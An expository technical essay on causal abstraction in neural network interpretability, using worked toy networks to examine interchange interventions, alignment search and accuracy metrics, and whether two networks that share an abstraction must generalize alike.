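# When two models share a high-level causal abstraction, must they generalize alike?

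## Causal models, neural networks and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a system counts as a correct simplification of a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) lists weather patterns, human brains and neural networks among the theory's applications so far. For a neural network, we already have a complete detailed description, the full list of weights and activations, but a human reader can learn almost nothing from it. Interpretability researchers want a short algorithm with a few meaningful variables, and evidence that parts of the network behave as those variables do. The algorithm is the high-level model, H, and the network is the low-level model, N.

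Suppose the same H describes two networks equally well. Researchers have intervened on the internal parts of both networks on some set of inputs (the tested domain), and those parts responded just as H predicts. Must the two networks also generalize alike, that is, give the same outputs on inputs outside the tested domain, at the level of detail H describes? If so, somebody who understood one network could predict the other, and safety arguments that infer a model's future behavior from its internal structure would gain support. The answer depends on what the claim that H describes both networks implies, and working that out requires some formal concepts.

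### The task and its circuit

The example here is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "alike" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "not alike" otherwise. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are alike, and (A, B, C, C) is not.

An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the left pair, compares the objects in the right pair, and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate returns 1 when its two input bits are equal and 0 when they differ. With the four objects coded as bits A1 to A4, the circuit is:

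- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), which is 1 when the left pair matches
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), which is 1 when the right pair matches
- C = XNOR(B1, B2), the answer

This is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. We run it by setting the inputs and applying the rules in order. The input 1, 1, 0, 1 gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0, so the pairs are not alike.

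The model is causal because it also specifies what would happen under an intervention. A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If B2 is held at 1, the right pair no longer affects the output, because B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4. On the same input, 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit then returns C = 1. That is the wrong answer to the task, but it is a fact about how the circuit works that the table of inputs and outputs doesn't contain.

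### A network that carries out the circuit

A neural network fits the same definition. Each neuron is a variable, and its rule is to take a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer below and apply a fixed function. Here the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention on a network overwrites some activations with chosen numbers. A researcher can read and set every variable in a network exactly, but can't intervene on a brain or an economy with any precision.

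Geiger, Harding and Icard build a network of thirteen neurons for the task. It has inputs X1 to X4, a first hidden layer (call it P1 to P4), a second hidden layer (Q1 to Q4) and one output, Y. Three weight matrices define it, with rows for the sending neurons and columns for the receiving ones:

```
        W1                    W2                  W3
  1   -1    0    0      1   -1    1    0         1
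 -1    1    0    0      1   -1    1    0         1
  0    0    1   -1     -1    1    0    1        -0.99
  0    0   -1    1     -1    1    0    1        -0.99
```

A positive Y means "not alike" (C = 0), and Y = 0 means "alike" (C = 1).

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, P1 and P2 receive X1 − X2 and X2 − X1, which are both 0. P3 receives 0 − 1, which ReLU turns into 0, and P4 receives 1 − 0 = 1. In the next layer, Q1 and Q2 compute the difference between P1 + P2 and P3 + P4 in opposite orders, so after ReLU, Q1 = 0 and Q2 = 1. Q3 and Q4 hold the two sums, 0 and 1. The output is Y = 0 + 1 − 0.99 × (0 + 1) = 0.01, which is positive, so the network correctly answers "not alike".

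The general pattern is easy to see if d1 stands for P1 + P2 and d2 for P3 + P4. On bits, each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatching one, and

Y = ReLU( |d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2) ).

Two matching pairs give 0, one mismatch gives 0.01, and two mismatches give −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The minus signs in W3 handle this last case. With plus signs, the output would be 1.98, and the network would get every input with two mismatching pairs wrong.

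### When the circuit is an abstraction of the network

The network gives the same answers as the circuit on all sixteen inputs. To carry out the circuit, it must also have parts that play the roles of B1 and B2. An alignment map (unrelated to AI alignment) specifies which part of the network's activity corresponds to each variable of H. In this network, B1 corresponds to the neurons P1 and P2, and its value is 1 if their activations are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to P3 and P4 in the same way. The network's inputs correspond to H's inputs, and C is 1 when Y is zero or less.

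Given an alignment map, exact abstraction is the requirement that two routes lead to the same place. Pick an intervention i on the network. One route performs i, runs the network, and translates the resulting state into values for the variables of H. The other translates i itself into an intervention on H, performs it there, and runs H. In symbols,

τ( Run(Nᵢ) ) = Run( H_ω(i) ),

where Nᵢ is the network under intervention i, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The equation has to hold for every permitted i. Rubenstein and colleagues stated this condition in 2017 under the name "exact transformation".

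That leaves the two translations unconstrained. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined explicitly in 2019, adds that each high-level variable must have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment map breaks down into three operations, and abstracting the thirteen-neuron network takes all three. The first drops the variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model, here the whole Q layer. The second merges the neurons in each group, so that P1 and P2 become a single variable. The third merges values, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) both become "mismatch", although which of the two occurs depends on which object has the larger code. The Q layer and the direction of the mismatch are background variables, parts of the network's state that the abstraction leaves out.

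The restriction to permitted interventions matters. Suppose somebody sets both P1 and P2 to 0.3 while the right pair matches. The two activations are equal, so the map would give "match", and H would return "alike". But the network passes on their sum, 0.6, and its output is 0.6 − 0.594 = 0.006, which means "not alike". This disagreement doesn't refute the abstraction, because no input made of bits ever puts P1 and P2 in that state, and the map only has to be defined on states the network actually reaches. Geiger and colleagues make the same restriction in general, limiting constructive abstraction to interventions within the bounds of what happens in the model on its input space. An abstraction is therefore always relative to a set of inputs, even when that set isn't stated.

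### Swapping a state from one run into another

An interchange intervention uses only states that the network really reaches, because it takes them from another run. The researcher runs the network on a base input and, at a chosen point, replaces part of its internal state with the state the same part takes on a source input. After the run finishes, the researcher makes the matching swap in H and compares the two answers.

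The base is again 1, 1, 0, 1, and the source is 0, 1, 1, 1. Only the left pair matches in the base, and only the right pair matches in the source. The swap copies the answer to "does the left pair match?" from source to base, which in the network means copying P1 and P2.

| Run | P1–P4 | Q1–Q4 | Y | Network's answer | B1, B2, C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike | 1, 0, 0 |
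| Source: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | not alike | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base, with P1 and P2 from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | alike | 0, 0, 1 |

The network and the circuit agree after the swap. This example is a stronger test than a random one because both inputs give "not alike" without the swap, so a network that merely copied its source's answer would fail. The network outputs "alike" only if the copied neurons encode the mismatch in the left pair and the rest of the network combines it with the mismatch in the right pair.

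We can verify this network without trying every swap. When the inputs are bits, P1 and P2 sum to 0 if the map reads their state as a match and to 1 if it reads it as a mismatch, and the output depends on P1 and P2 only through this sum. The same is true of P3 and P4. Every swap therefore falls under one of the cases worked out above, so the abstraction is exact. Geiger and colleagues instead test every combination on a larger handcrafted network, in which the objects are three shapes, each represented by a pair of numbers. There are 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources, and their code confirms that the network and the algorithm match on all of them.

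Swaps also let the researcher name a group of neurons instead of writing out the full alignment map. The group's state on an input then represents the high-level variable's value on that input. If two inputs put the group in the same state but H assigns them different values, the proposed alignment has failed. The justification for testing abstraction with swaps comes from a 2021 paper by Geiger and co-authors. As Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) summarize it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the abstraction relation holds when swaps on matched variables have equivalent effects in the two models.

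### Rotated directions and distributed alignment search

In the handcrafted network every variable of H has neurons to itself. Networks that come out of training are rarely so tidy: a single neuron contributes to several variables, and each variable is spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues show what goes wrong with a smaller network, which computes AND (true only if both inputs are true). Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs turned through 20 degrees:

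h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2  and  h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The network outputs "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive, which is correct on all four inputs. We can test whether h1 represents x1 and h2 represents x2 with an interchange intervention. The base input is false–true, with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is true–true, with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Copying x1 from the source should give true–true, so the output should be "true". But copying h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false". The intervention succeeds if we first rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees, which recovers the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the x1 coordinate from the source and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is "true". The network therefore represents both variables, but along axes that aren't aligned with the neurons.

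This motivates a looser standard, which Geiger, Harding and Icard call abstraction-under-translation. H need only be a constructive abstraction of the network after some reversible change of coordinates. A rotation is a modest change of this kind, and most interpretability work uses only linear changes. If any reversible change is allowed, the standard becomes far too easy to meet. Swapping the value of a rotated coordinate slightly changes every neuron in the layer, and each neuron's value still depends partly on the base input, so the swap isn't a hard intervention on any neuron. Geiger and colleagues, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2025, extended the theory to cover such cases. They require the new interventions to combine as hard ones do. Interventions on different variables can be applied in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable cancels the earlier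 one.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the 2023 alignment paper, learns the rotation for a trained network. The procedure starts from a base input, one or more source inputs and a choice of which high-level variables to swap. Running H with that swap gives a target answer. The network then processes the same inputs, and at a chosen layer DAS rotates the activations, replaces some of the base run's coordinates with those of the source runs, rotates back and lets the run finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the cross-entropy loss between the network's answer and the target. The network's weights and the rules of H stay fixed, so the search changes only the alignment map. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

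Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality, with each object represented by a random vector. The network solved the task perfectly, even on vectors that were not in its training data. In the first layer, DAS found directions for B1 and B2 that scored 1.00 on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the two models agree. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60. The DAS scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they are better evidence that suitable directions exist than that those directions are reliable. Two comparisons strengthen the result. An alternative H whose only internal variable was the identity of one object scored about 0.5, which is chance. The directions for "the left pair matches" also could not be split to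 isolate a part that encodes the identity of the left pair's first object, which suggests that the network stores the relation itself.

### Three things two models can share

Two models may share their outputs on the tested inputs, and this can be all they share. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the task in which one variable computes the final answer directly from all four bits. Another variable records whether the left pair matches, but nothing downstream uses it. Its outputs agree with those of the three-gate circuit on all sixteen inputs. Flip the left-pair variable, however, and the three-gate circuit changes its answer while this one doesn't. (A sufficiently contrived translation still turns one circuit into the other, which is why the choice of permitted translations is a serious matter.)

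They may also share an algorithm, meaning that each has a part corresponding to B1 and a part corresponding to B2, and swaps on those parts have the effects that H predicts. The thirteen-neuron network and the trained one share an algorithm in this sense, even though one stores its variables in separate neurons and the other stores them along rotated directions.

Finally, two models may share their detailed mechanism, meaning the same weights or at least the same way of computing each step. An abstraction omits this detail by design, but the detail can affect how a model handles new inputs. Suppose we change −0.99 to −0.1 in both places in W3 of the thirteen-neuron network. On bits, one mismatch now gives Y = 0.9 and two mismatches give −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0, so every answer stays the same. The same alignment map works, and the three-gate circuit is an exact abstraction of both networks.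 But the networks disagree on the input 2, 0, 1, 0, which includes an object with the code 2. Both pairs mismatch, so the right answer is "alike". The original network outputs ReLU(1 − 0.99 × 3) = 0, which is "alike", while the altered one outputs 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, which is "not alike".

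## What an exact shared abstraction guarantees, and for which inputs

The two thirteen-neuron networks, one with −0.99 in its last weight matrix and one with −0.1, disagree on the input 2, 0, 1, 0. They always agree when the inputs are bits, and a short proof shows that they must. If H exactly abstracts two networks on a domain D, with the same input and output maps for both, then the networks' answers match at H's level of detail everywhere in D.

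Call the networks N₁ and N₂, and take any input x in D. Feeding x to a network counts as an intervention, since it sets the input variables, so the equation for exact abstraction has to hold for it. Write τ_in for the map from the networks' inputs to H's inputs, and τ_out for the map from their outputs to H's outputs. Then

τ_out( N₁(x) ) = H( τ_in(x) ) = τ_out( N₂(x) ).

The middle term is the same for both networks, so their translated outputs are equal. The same argument applies when a researcher copies B1 from the same source input into both networks. Each must give the answer that H gives after that swap, so either both networks change their answers or neither does.

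For ordinary inputs, though, the proof uses only the fact that each network computes H's function on D, and doesn't use B1 or B2. Anybody could check that fact by running the networks and reading their outputs. Looking inside them therefore doesn't help predict their ordinary behavior on D, so if shared internal structure helps with prediction, it must do so outside D.

### What goes wrong without each condition

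A shared exact abstraction guarantees that two networks give the same outputs only if their input maps match. Suppose the abstraction H computes AND. In one network, an input of 1 means "true", so it outputs "true" only on 1, 1. In another, an input of 0 means "true", so it outputs "true" only on 0, 0. H exactly abstracts both, each under its own input map, but their outputs are opposite on 0, 0 and on 1, 1.

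The output maps have to match too. Suppose we copy the thirteen-neuron network and add a last step that reverses its answer, so that a positive output now means "alike". The three-gate circuit abstracts the copy just as well if we also reverse the output map. But if we read both networks' outputs the same way, they disagree on all sixteen inputs.

The networks agree only at H's level of detail. When exactly one pair mismatches, the −0.99 network outputs 0.01 and the −0.1 network outputs 0.9. The output map turns both into "not alike". A user who read the number as confidence would see a ninetyfold difference that the circuit cannot represent.

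The abstraction also has to be exact. The circuit still describes the answers of the plus-sign version of the network on twelve inputs out of sixteen, but on the four with two mismatching pairs that version disagrees with the original every time. (Approximate abstraction, the subject of the next section, has to deal with errors that cluster like this.)

Finally, H has to be deterministic. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) develops a more general theory in which a variable's rule may give probabilities instead of a single value. In that setting, the same proof shows only that the two systems have equal output distributions. For example, if H's output is a fair coin toss, two systems whose outputs are set by separate fair coin tosses both fit H but disagree half the time.

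The maps for the internal variables, by contrast, can differ as much as they like, and the proof goes through unchanged.

### How large the domain is

The guarantee depends on D, and definitions differ on how large D must be. Beckers and Halpern require the alignment map to cover every possible state of the low-level model, while Geiger and colleagues let it leave states out. If neurons may take any real value, the stricter rule disqualifies the map used so far for the thirteen-neuron network, because that map doesn't cover the state in which P1 and P2 are both 0.3.

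In current practice, D is a data set. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction as a condition on every pair in a given set of input pairs. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating variables inside networks, states that high interchange intervention accuracy supports the proposed alignment on the evaluated pairs but does not by itself establish exact abstraction. A test on pairs covers ordinary behavior only if some pairs match an input with itself. For those pairs, the swap changes nothing, and interchange intervention accuracy becomes plain accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note.

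The same H can also be an exact abstraction of two networks on different domains. If the pairs differ by nonzero amounts d1 and d2, the thirteen-neuron network's output before the final ReLU is 0.01 times the larger difference minus 1.99 times the smaller. This is never positive for whole-number codes from 0 to 199, so the circuit remains an exact abstraction on all of them. The network first goes wrong when a code reaches 200, as on the input 200, 0, 1, 0. For the −0.1 network, the corresponding output is 0.9 times the larger difference minus 1.1 times the smaller, and the abstraction fails as soon as a code reaches 2. The proof guarantees agreement only where both abstractions hold, which for this pair is on bits. Tests on bits would not show that the abstraction holds over a range of codes a hundred times larger for one network than for the other.

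### One more input

No amount of testing on D removes this problem, because for any network and any abstraction of it that is valid on D, there is a second network that passes every test on D just as well but gives a different answer on one input outside D. A discussion under the LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* contains a proof by construction.

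Suppose the inputs in D are numbered from 1 to n, and H abstracts a network N on them. We build N⁺ by keeping all of N's rules except the output rule. The new output rule matches N's for inputs up to n, and from n + 1 on it returns a fixed value that doesn't translate into H's answer for input n + 1. Since the old rule still applies to every base input in D, N⁺ responds as N does to every intervention on an internal variable, and H abstracts N⁺ on D exactly as well as it abstracts N. The abstraction fails on the larger domain, where N⁺ and H disagree on input n + 1. To make N⁺ disagree with N, we choose a value that translates differently from N's answer on n + 1. Such a value exists unless the output map sends every output to the same high-level value.

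A commenter had suggested a slightly different version, in which each input has an extra label. The model ignores labels up to n and adds 1 to all its variables when the label is above n.

An ordinary neural network can do the same with very little equipment. Give the thirteen-neuron network one more neuron in its first hidden layer:

T = ReLU( X1 − X2 + X3 − X4 − 3 ).

Another neuron in the second hidden layer passes T on to the output with a weight of 5. When the inputs are bits, X1 − X2 + X3 − X4 is at most 2, so T is always 0. The enlarged network therefore behaves exactly like the original in all 16³ = 4,096 combinations of a base and two sources. If we also allow the code 2, there are 81 possible inputs, and T is positive on only one of them, 2, 0, 2, 0. Both pairs mismatch there, so the right answer is "alike", which the original network gives by outputting ReLU(0 − 3.96) = 0. The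 enlarged network outputs ReLU(−3.96 + 5) = 1.04, which means "not alike". The two networks agree on the other 80 inputs.

The post's author did not find the general result surprising. Something has to rule out networks like N⁺, and the author urged mechanistic interpretability researchers to think harder about which assumptions would do so. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize interpretability findings that don't generalize and causal claims that go beyond the evidence. They want researchers to work out which data or assumptions each inference requires.

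The definition of abstraction allows models like N⁺, even if they are artificial. Ruling them out requires the further assumption that training rarely produces a rule with an added special case. That assumption may well be right, but some counterexamples don't need a special case.

### An abstraction that names the wrong cause

The post's main example is a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, that are always equal, so the only input pairs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A variable X3 takes its value from X1, and the output X5 takes its value from X3. X1 therefore causes the output, while X2 and a fourth variable, X4, have no effect on it.

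The proposed H is a chain of three variables, Y1, Y2 and Y3, in which each copies the one before. H would be a fair description if Y1, Y2 and Y3 were aligned with X1, X3 and X5, but the post aligns Y1 with X2 instead. This alignment gets the cause wrong but still passes. For example, on inputs 0, 0, setting X3 to 1 makes the output 1. This state translates to Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1, Y3 = 1, and setting Y2 to 1 in the chain gives the same values. The other interventions on Y2 also match.

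Changing X2 alone would expose the mistake, because nothing would happen, but it would also produce the input 0, 1 or 1, 0, and neither is in D. According to a footnote in the post, readers who are uneasy about this can treat X1 and X2 as a single input variable with two possible values. No intervention inside D can then separate them.

We can apply the example directly to the question about two networks by adding a second model, N₂, which is identical except that X3 takes its value from X2. The misaligned chain exactly abstracts both models, with the same input and output maps.

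| Inputs and intervention | Output of H, reading X2 | N₁, which uses X1 | N₂, which uses X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 with X3 set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 with X3 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 (not in D) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each model follows one simple rule on every input, and a learner that saw only equal inputs would have no reason to prefer either rule. But the models give opposite answers whenever the inputs are unequal.

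The post's author sees the wrong prediction on 1, 0 as a symptom of a worse problem. The abstraction says that X2 causes the output, but X1 actually does. It therefore misdescribes how the model works even on 0, 0 and 1, 1, where all the abstraction's predictions are correct. The author is less concerned that causal abstractions carry no guarantee about generalization, writing, "but really, why would they?"

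A commenter disagreed, arguing that models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on special ones, and that we'd want to explain the typical case. On this view, the explanation should state which inputs it holds for, here those where X1 equals X2. The author agreed that this condition is sufficient for correct predictions, but denied that it makes H a good explanation of the mechanism.

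The commenter's rule would prevent the false prediction, and researchers could adopt it at once. But with the condition attached, H makes no prediction for 1, 0, while the chain aligned with X1 gives the right one for N₁. The author's complaint therefore matters in practice and not just to philosophers of explanation, because two alignments can pass all the same tests when only one of them is useful on a new input. To find out which, researchers have to look at something the tests on D leave out. In this case, reading the rule for X3 is enough. A neural network's rules can be read from its weights, although this is very hard in large networks.

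### How a swap can test an input nobody has run

There is one way that tests on D determine the output on inputs outside D. If we split a network at a hidden layer, the earlier layers turn an input x into a hidden state, and the later layers, G, turn that state into an output. We can write the state as (a, b, r), where a and b each carry a different one of H's variables and r is the background. If the network stores its variables along rotated directions, a, b and r are coordinates after the rotation.

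An ordinary run on x tests G on (a(x), b(x), r(x)). Swapping the first variable, with base x and source s, tests G on (a(s), b(x), r(x)). If the abstraction is exact, the output of the swap is H's answer with the first variable taken from s and the second from x. If a new input z puts the network in the same state as the swap did, G must return the same output, so the swap has in effect already tested z.

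This works only if (a, b, r) is the network's complete state at that point, so that no path from input to output bypasses it. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the complete state includes the activations at every position in the text. When a researcher swaps activations at one position, the activations at all other positions belong to r or b.

For example, the swap in the previous section between the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 put the first hidden layer in the state (0, 1, 0, 1), which the network would also reach on the input 0, 1, 0, 1. Swapping in the other direction produces (0, 0, 0, 0), the state for any input with two matching pairs. We therefore know the network's answers on nine of the sixteen bit inputs from two ordinary runs and two swaps. These are the inputs in which each pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1 or 0, 1. The other seven contain a pair 1,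 0, which puts the neurons in a state that none of these tests has covered.

The number of covered states grows quickly. Suppose that 100 inputs each give different values of a, b and r:

- Ordinary runs cover 100 states.
- Swaps of a alone cover 100 × 100 = 10,000, of which 9,900 are new.
- Swaps that take a and b from two separate sources cover 100³ = 1,000,000.

With k variables of H at the layer, the figure is 100 to the power k + 1. These figures are upper limits, since inputs often share values. In the first hidden layer of the thirteen-neuron network, for example, the sixteen inputs made of bits produce only nine states, and swaps can't produce any others.

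The million states built from 100 inputs all use one of the same 100 backgrounds, because swaps recombine the values of H's variables and leave r as it was in the base run. The neuron T is part of r and is 0 on every bit input, so it is 0 after every swap, and the swaps never test what the later layers do when it is 1. A large network has thousands of continuous activations at each layer, so a new input will almost never reproduce a tested background exactly. Extending the guarantee from tested states to nearby ones requires a further assumption about how sharply the later layers respond to small changes. Lorenz and Tull call this limited relation interchange abstraction, which is constructive abstraction restricted to states that the low-level model itself gives rise to.

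Moreover, swaps test only G, so they show what the later layers do with a state but not which state a new input will produce. Suppose another variant of the thirteen-neuron network has an extra layer at the front that replaces any code above 1 with 1. This layer doesn't change bits, so the variant passes every test that the original passes, and the two networks are identical from the first comparison onward. Now suppose both receive 7, 7, 5, 4. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct output is "not alike". The original reaches the state (0, 0, 1, 0), which it also reaches on 1, 1, 1, 0, and gives the correct output. The variant turns the input into 1, 1, 1, 1, which makes the mismatched pair match, so it reaches (0, 0, 0, 0) and outputs "alike". Researchers could have tested both states thoroughly, and the later layers of both networks do exactly what those tests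 showed.

Geiger and colleagues describe the same dependence in a child who has solved the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child follows the three-gate algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we'd expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. But the child must first encode the arrows as values of A3 and A4, so that the comparison already used for faces can apply to them. If the child failed, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that whatever plays the role of B2 represents sameness only within a limited domain. They hold that predictions about new cases depend on how a system implements an algorithm, as well as on which algorithm it implements. Trained networks also have encoding failures, which a later section covers.

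Two networks must agree on an input z outside D if z puts each network in a state that tests on that network have covered, and the two states stand for the same values of H's variables. We could check this by running both networks on z as far as the hidden layer, but then we could just as easily finish the runs and compare the answers. The argument saves work only when we can show, without running the networks, which states a whole class of inputs will produce. The weights make this easy for the thirteen-neuron network. Its first layer depends only on the difference within each pair, so every input in which the two numbers in each pair differ by at most 1 produces one of the nine states that bits produce. The −0.1 network has the same first layer. Together with this fact about the weights, sixteen tests on each network establish that the two agree on infinitely many inputs, including 7, 7,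 5, 4.

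## Approximate abstraction and what interchange intervention accuracy measures

Abstractions of trained networks are rarely exact, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and H agree. To compute a share we have to decide which swaps count and how much weight each one gets, so the full formula includes a probability distribution P:

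IIA = Σ P(b, s, X) × 1[ τ_out( N(b; X ← s) ) = H(b; X ← s) ]

Here b is the base input, s is the source input and X is the high-level variable to swap. N(b; X ← s) is the network's output on b when the part aligned with X takes the state it has on s, and H(b; X ← s) is H's output on b when X takes the value it has on s. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The error rate, e, is 1 − IIA.

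In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) give every ordered pair of inputs the same weight, 1/n² for n inputs. There are usually too many pairs to run, so in practice they sample pairs at random.

A different P gives a different score for the same network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, considers tests that swap each high-level variable with probability p, and argues that changing p changes the claim under test. With ten variables and p = 0.1, about 35% of the tests swap nothing and are ordinary runs. With p = 0.5, only about one test in a thousand swaps nothing, so a score of 95% would mean much more.

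IIA also scores a network only against H's answer, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. A network could score 100% even if swapping one variable had the wrong effect on another internal variable, as long as the answer was correct. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that a perfect score does not certify causal abstraction in the general sense. Geiger and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by removing all but one of H's internal variables before each test, although each test is then of a simpler H.

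### Right on every input, wrong on six swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small network that computes AND. It has two hidden neurons,

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2  and  h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2,

and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 − 1 is positive. This quantity is 0.05 on true–true and at most −0.45 on the other inputs, so the network is right on all four. H has a variable V1 that copies x1 and a variable V2 that copies x2, and the alignment map pairs V1 with h1 and V2 with h2.

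Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. H returns "true" after eight of them. These are the four that swap V1:

| Source | Base | h1 from source | h2 from base | h1 + h2 − 1 | Network | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true–true | true–true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true | true |
| true–true | false–true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false | true |
| true–false | true–true | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false | true |
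| true–false | false–true | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false | true |

Swapping V2 gives the same four sums with source and base exchanged, so three more swaps fail. On the 24 swaps where H returns "false", the network does too. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

On true–true, the network needs both 0.05 contributions to exceed the threshold, and in the failed swaps one or both are missing. It correctly outputs "true" on only two swaps, both of which replace part of true–true with itself and so change nothing. It fails on every swap where the base and source differ and the answer should be "true".

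A score of 81.25% is only 6.25 points above the 75% that a network would get by always outputting "false". Geiger and colleagues then apply one step of interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights so that its swaps give the same results as H's. This raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs.

Large models need a baseline too. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a language model from that year with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price falls between two bounds. At one location, an H with a variable for each bound scored 0.83 with a learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. Two rival hypotheses reached 0.70 and 0.72 at their best locations, but random rotations already gave them about 0.60. (High scores in untrained networks are a further problem, which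 a later section covers.)

### Worst-case and average error

IIA is one way to make abstraction approximate, and an older definition is much stricter. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start with a distance d between states of H. For every permitted intervention i and every input u, they compare the two routes that exact abstraction requires to end in the same place. H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of N if

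d( τ(Nᵢ(u)), H_ω(i)(τ_in(u)) ) ≤ α  for every i and u,

under the most favorable choice of input map τ_in. With α = 0, this is exact abstraction.

Suppose the distance is 1 when two answers differ and 0 when they agree. One failed swap then raises α to 1, so the AND network gets the same α as a network that fails every test. This standard is too strict for many purposes. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Somebody could in principle do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but we don't expect a theory of thermostats to cover that case.

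They therefore also define versions that use probabilities. For each high-level intervention, one of these averages the error over the inputs and over the low-level interventions that could carry it out, then reports the worst average. In the AND network, setting V1 to "true" can use either of two sources and any of four bases, and three of the eight combinations fail, so the error on this measure is 0.375. The error under IIA is 0.1875, because IIA also averages in the easy swaps that set a variable to "false".

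Another of their measures is the probability that the error reaches a threshold β, which suits users who can tolerate small errors but not serious ones.

A network can have a small average error in its outputs and still have a low IIA, because a small error can change the answer. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a lower bound on IIA. Let D be the mean squared error in the logits (the raw scores for the possible answers), and suppose that after every swap the network's top score exceeds the next by at least γ. Then IIA is at least 1 − 4D/γ². If D is 0.01 and γ is 1, IIA is at least 96%. If D is the same but γ is 0.2, the bound is 0%, which any IIA satisfies. The original thirteen-neuron network outputs only 0.01 when one pair mismatches, so an error slightly larger than that could reverse its answer.

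### What two scores imply together

Suppose two networks have error rates e1 and e2 against the same H, on the same distribution of swaps, with the same input and output maps. If both agree with H after a swap, they agree with each other. They can disagree only where at least one of them fails, so

P(disagree) ≤ e1 + e2.

Each network has its own alignment map, as in the exact case. If both have an IIA of 98%, they disagree on at most 4% of the swaps.

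Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a bound of the same form for ordinary classifiers, with the correct labels in place of H. If the best classifier has error rate R and a competitor's is at most ε higher, their predictions conflict on at most 2R + ε of the data. Their smallest example reaches this limit with 100 data points in four equal groups and four classifiers, each wrong on a different group. All four are 75% accurate, and any two disagree on half the points. They also found that, in a real data set used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with the best one on more than 17% of the people.

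The 4% bound applies only to the distribution used in the tests. Suppose new swaps come from a distribution Q, under which no swap is more than R times as likely as it was under P. Adding up the probability of the swaps on which the networks disagree gives

Q(disagree) ≤ R × P(disagree) ≤ R × (e1 + e2).

If each network errs on 2% of the tests and the ratio is 20, the bound on their disagreement is 20 × 4% = 80%. The networks reach this bound if they fail on separate 2% slices of the tests and swaps from those slices become 20 times as common. At a ratio of 25, the bound is 100%, so it no longer rules out any level of disagreement.

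Large ratios arise easily because a swap involves two inputs. If the base and source are drawn independently and some kind of input becomes five times as common, swaps between two inputs of that kind become 25 times as common. For inputs that were never in the tests, there is no finite ratio and so no bound. The special-case neuron T in the previous section shows what can happen on such inputs.

Worst-case error doesn't have this weakness inside the tested domain. If one network is always within α1 of H and the other is always within α2, they are always within α1 + α2 of each other, however often each swap occurs. But researchers have to check every case or prove that the bounds hold for all of them.

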